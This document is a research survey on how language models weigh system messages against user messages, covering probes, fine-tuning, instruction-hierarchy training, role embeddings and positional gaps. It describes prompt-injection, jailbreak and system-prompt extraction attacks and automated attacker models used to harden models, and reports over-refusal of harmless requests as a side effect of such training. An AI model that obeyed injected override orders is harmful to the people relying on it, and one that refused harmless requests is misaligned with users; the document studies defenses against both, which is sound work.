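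Some of these outcomes are easy to predict without looking inside the model, because certain constraints nearly always win. A classifier given only the constraint, the style of each message and what each message required reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points. The best probes for Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, which is 20 and 16 points above the same kind of baseline. These two results are less striking because the best readings came from tokens the models had generated, and the text may already have shown the choice by then.

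The probes show that the activations contain information about which instruction the model will follow, but not that the model represents a general ranking of system over user. If it used one shared signal, a probe trained on one category of constraint should work on the others. When tested on other categories, the probes averaged 50% accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B, no better than chance, and 56% for gpt-oss-20b. The models may resolve different kinds of conflict in different ways. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) also reports separate internal patterns for conflicts between roles and conflicts between social cues. The model detected the role conflicts more strongly but resolved only the social ones consistently.

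Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by adding a direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it wrote. They trained one probe on each of four conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Adding this average at the twelfth layer raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, excluding broken outputs such as endless repetition. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. Evidently, a probe can accurately predict the model's choice by detecting something that correlates with the choice but doesn't control it.

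The intervention was tested on only one model and four conflicts, and it barely worked in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side (system message or user). Some answers counted as successes were also poor. In one example, the user asked for ways to save money and required the past tense, while the system message required the present. The altered model answered in the future tense that the user would not be able to find any. The scoring program counted this as following the system message because the answer avoided the past tense.

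## How training and chat format shape the effect

A model gives system messages special weight only if it was trained to. Changing the training data can change whether the same base model follows instructions better in the system message or the user message. Training on conflicts between the two has made the system message very hard for users to override in some recent models. The chat format affects how easily a model can tell the roles apart, but marking them more clearly has had mixed results.

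### Why models have to learn the role

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this embedding depends on the token itself and not on who wrote it. The word "French" starts with the same numbers in a system message and in a user message. The model also receives each token's position, but nothing in this input ranks one message above another.

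The model can identify each message's role from the chat template's markers. Llama 3's template, for example, names the role at the start of each message. Later layers can pass this information on to the rest of the message, but the model still has to learn which role takes priority. Mu and colleagues note that a learned priority is vulnerable to accidental errors and deliberate manipulation, and that few companies have published details of the relevant training data.

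### Training the same model in two ways

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of training because the models differ in too many other ways. Mu and colleagues instead fine-tuned one base model, Llama 3 8B, on two sets of example conversations, each with about 151,000 examples. The ordinary set had generic system messages, such as one asking for a long, detailed answer. The richer set drew on eight sources, which included system messages from real applications, detailed personas, tool use and attempted attacks.

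The table shows the perfect-response rate on System-IFEval and on the version that puts the same constraints at the start of the user message.

| Training data | System message (%) | User message (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9 | 53.4 | −2.5 |
| Richer | 59.6 | 56.0 | +3.6 |

The richer data reversed the placement effect. It raised the score by 8.7 points for constraints in the system message but by only 2.6 points for constraints in the user message. When each constraint is counted separately, the gains are 6.8 and 0.2 points. Training on the richer data seems to have improved how the model handles system messages in particular, not just how well it follows constraints in general.

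This is causal evidence about the training data because both versions started from the same base model. The reversal could be chance, since the placement effect changed by only 6.1 points, with a margin of about ±9. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points, which gives a margin of about ±6.4 points on the difference between two placements if the samples are independent. The real margins are probably narrower because the requests were the same throughout. The 8.7-point gain for system messages is better supported than the reversal. The two datasets differed in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show which examples made the difference.

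Mu and colleagues then tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In about a third of the 30,000 pairs, GPT-4o wrote the better response and a weaker model, Mistral 7B, wrote the worse one. In the others, the worse response followed a different system message or a relaxed version of the constraints. Adding DPO after training on the richer data raised System-IFEval scores by about 15 to 29 points for four small base models. SimPO, a similar method that needs less memory, added only two to four points. There are no user-message scores for these models, so the gains may reflect better constraint following in both system and user messages.

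The same methods had very different effects on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for chat. In the next table, the first column of scores is for System-IFEval. The second is for rules the user tries to break, the third is for a game in which players attack or correctly use a secret access code, and the last is for the conversations with distracting examples of unrelated tasks.

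| Further training | Constraints (%) | Contested rules (%) | Access code (%) | Distractions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
| Richer data | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 29.2 |
| DPO | 77.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 83.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

The richer data alone made the model much better at upholding rules when a user challenged them, but not at following undisputed constraints. DPO alone had almost the opposite effect, so training can evidently improve one ability without the other. With both, the model did well on all four tests, but its MMLU score fell by about two points.

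Training also reduced the benefit of classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the system message's effect on each predicted token. On the distraction test, the best guidance settings added 15.5 points for the original Llama model but under three for the version with both kinds of training. Guidance also helped the original model much more on System-IFEval. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies mechanisms already present in the model. On contested rules, it added at most 1.7 points for the original model, so amplifying the system message apparently did little to make the model prioritize it when instructions conflicted.

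### Training a ranking of roles

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's early method for training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The training data distinguishes lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones from those that are not.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" uses a method called context synthesis for compatible instructions. A model writes a combined request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines. The parts go into messages of different ranks. The training target is the response the model would give if the whole request were in the system message. This teaches the model to combine instructions from several messages, as it must when following an ordinary system message.

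For incompatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues used context ignorance, which trains the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If the system message asks for a translation and the user's text contains an order to print something else, the model should translate that order. To collect these training answers, they instructed a model, in an extra system message, to treat instructions in the text as data. They discarded the failed attempts and trained on the rest without the extra message. When ignoring the instruction left no sensible way to proceed, they trained the model to refuse.

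"The Instruction Hierarchy" fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of a hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, using supervised learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A comparison model had similar training without the hierarchy examples. The hierarchy data improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The two models had about the same general abilities. Describing the hierarchy in a system message was much less effective than training on it.

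The main drawback was that the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that resembled attacks. The tests measured attacks and refusals, but not whether the model met word limits or format rules more often. According to Mu and colleagues, OpenAI used this kind of training for GPT-4o mini, which still scored slightly lower on System-IFEval when constraints were in the system message than when they were in the user message.

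### Rewards checked by code

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, developed a newer OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning. It ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *Cᵢ* be the responses allowed by the instructions of the role with rank *i*. The acceptable set after considering that role is

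*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires English. If the user asks for fewer than 50 words, acceptable responses are in English and under 50 words. If the user asks for French instead, no response satisfies both instructions, so any English response remains acceptable. Taken literally, the formula would also discard a word limit sent in the same message as the request for French. The accompanying explanation is more sensible because it discards only the conflicting instruction.

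Each training task begins with a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message and a Python program that checks the response. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", avoiding emoji, producing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six of them. A second model fills the slot with an attack. It proposes a message, tests it on the model in training and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts.

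The model in training writes several responses to the final attack. The program rewards those that obey the high-ranking instruction, and training makes similar responses more likely. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder attacks. Other tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. The model gets no reward for refusing these requests.

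Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the system message (System-IFEval) | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| User contradicts the system message | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| User contradicts the developer message | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Developer contradicts the system message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
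| Complying with harmless access-code requests | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains were larger when the system message conflicted with the user than on undisputed constraints. The four-point gain on System-IFEval has a margin of error of about three points if the test used all of its roughly 460 requests. Several of the training tasks closely resemble that test, and there is no score for the same constraints in the user message, so the gain could come from better constraint following in general. The lower chat win rate and preference score are a drawback for an assistant that rarely has to settle conflicts.

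The gains carried over to new attacks written by people. Guo and colleagues paid 127 workers to attack the models, let them revise their attempts and offered bonuses for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33 for the original).

A model could score well on conflicts by ignoring or refusing almost everything a user asks, so the harmless tasks are important in training. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher (0.957 against 0.941), but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

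Training also made some prompting techniques less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. Guo and colleagues found that, with the trained model, such additions improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. A reminder that helps one model may therefore be worth removing after an upgrade.

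Other researchers are trying different training signals. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes preference pairs made from two text-processing instructions. Python programs carry out each instruction to produce the two responses, so no language model has to write them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and treats violations of the highest-ranked ones as more severe.

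### What system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on instruction hierarchy evaluations, in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions with attacks generated by an automated model called GPT-Red. The previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol already failed only about 0.05% of these direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

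These scores are far higher than those of the older models in IHEval and *Control Illusion*, but the tests differ, and resisting an obvious attack may be easier than choosing between two ordinary format requests. OpenAI also trains with the GPT-Red approach, so the score may be higher than it would be against unfamiliar attacks. The card's other prompt-injection score, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, covers malicious instructions in third-party content. Neither score reflects missed word limits or compares the system message with the user message.

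In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A system message can therefore improve behaviour even in a model with extensive safety training. But the improvement comes from the content of the instructions, and the comparison doesn't test whether putting them in the system role matters.

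Obeying the system message can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 regressed slightly on a test of susceptibility to harmful system prompts, in which the model should refuse to follow the system message. A single score for system-message adherence would be misleading if it counted obeying harmful instructions as a success.

### Learning the role or a shortcut

A model can do well on tests of the hierarchy without recognizing the roles. If attacks in training always appear in user messages, the model may learn to disregard text that looks like an attack, wherever it appears. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user message contained one. The researchers then added an order to ignore the constraints,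 either to the user message or to the end of the system message.

Before special training, the model refused 100% of the time when the order came from the user and 74% when it was in the system message. After training on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the message's role affected refusals less than before. This suggests that the model had learned to reject a suspicious phrase. However, the experiment used a reconstruction of OpenAI's training data and only 50 requests, and refusing is a defensible response to a system message that contradicts itself.

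One of the original tests also supports this. Wallace and colleagues put jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, in the system message. Training on the hierarchy data improved resistance to these jailbreaks by over 30%, but they should have become more effective if the data had only taught the model to give system messages more authority.

To keep models from memorizing attacks, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples. In one, the system message asks whether a text is a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. This training raised resistance to four sets of attacks from 0–10% to 33–90%.

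The model had partly learned to recognize types of task. It still followed a user's request to check grammar, because grammar checking had often been a system instruction in training. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's responses stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to between 72% and 96%.

The improved model turned out to rely on how close text was to the start of the input. In one test, the system message told it to check for a password and answer yes or no, while the user tried to make it say another word. It initially resisted every attack, but its success rate fell below 50% when "You are an AI assistant" and other general instructions came before the password rule. Putting the same text after the rule reduced the success rate much less.

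The meaning of the general instructions might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also inserted empty tokens before the rule and, separately, changed only the rule's position numbers. Again, the farther the rule was from the start, the less likely the model was to treat it as an instruction. The researchers think the model prioritized the first few tokens and treated everything after them, in either message, about equally.

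System messages nearly always come first in training, so the training examples rarely separate the effect of the system role from the effect of coming first. A model that learned to rely only on position would give similar weight to an instruction at the start of the user message when there is no system message. This may partly explain why placement often makes little difference. Some models do learn more than position. In WhoWins, for example, gpt-oss-120b followed a late system message much more often than the same text in a late user message.

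### Making the roles easier to tell apart

Wang and colleagues argue that blocking each shortcut with new examples would never end, because models would learn other shortcuts. They instead strengthen the signal that separates the roles by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token is at position *k*, the first user token normally has position *k* + 1. In their method it has position *k* + 1 + *d*, where *d* is 256 or 512 in the main tests. The order within each message stays the same, and they train the model with the gap in place.

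The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted after training on the original examples, without the swapped ones.

| Attack set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

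The gap helped most against attempts to extract the system prompt in the TensorTrust set. The only drop was for Llama on Gandalf Summarization, and at about six of 114 attacks it could be chance. With the swapped examples included, the gap also made models less sensitive to text inserted before the rule. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% to 97% with the gap and 98% without it. Training the role markers' embeddings had little effect, so the separation seems to work better when it affects every token.

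These models learned to treat everything in the user message as data. An ordinary chat model has to follow most user instructions, so the results don't show that a gap would help it follow a format rule in normal conversation.

Wu and colleagues mark every token in a different way. They worry that a few role markers at the start of a message will lose influence in a long input and that attackers could copy them. Their method adds a second, learned embedding for the role:

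input = token embedding + role embedding.

The model has four role embeddings, for system text, user text, outside data and its own output, so "French" in the system message no longer starts with the same numbers as "French" in the user message. Wu and colleagues report average gains in robustness of up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Both benchmarks consist mainly of attacks, such as text that tries to make the model write "hacked".

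Mu and colleagues found much less benefit when they added role embeddings to four small models trained on the richer data. On System-IFEval, the score fell by 3.7 points for Llama 3 8B and changed by less than one point for the other three. On contested rules, Qwen 2.5 7B gained 13.8 points, but the others gained no more than 1.5. Their implementation may have differed from the original. Role embeddings also require changes to the model's code, so a developer using a commercial API can't add them. Those changes also make the model incompatible with some fast software for running models.

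Some templates mark the system message less clearly than Llama's does. DeepSeek R1's published template puts the system text at the start of the conversation with no tokens to identify it. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that following system messages was not a priority for DeepSeek. On all five of their main benchmarks, R1 scored lower than their best version of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The template may have contributed, but the two models also had very different training. Separating these causes would require training the same model on the same conversations with and without tokens marking the system message.
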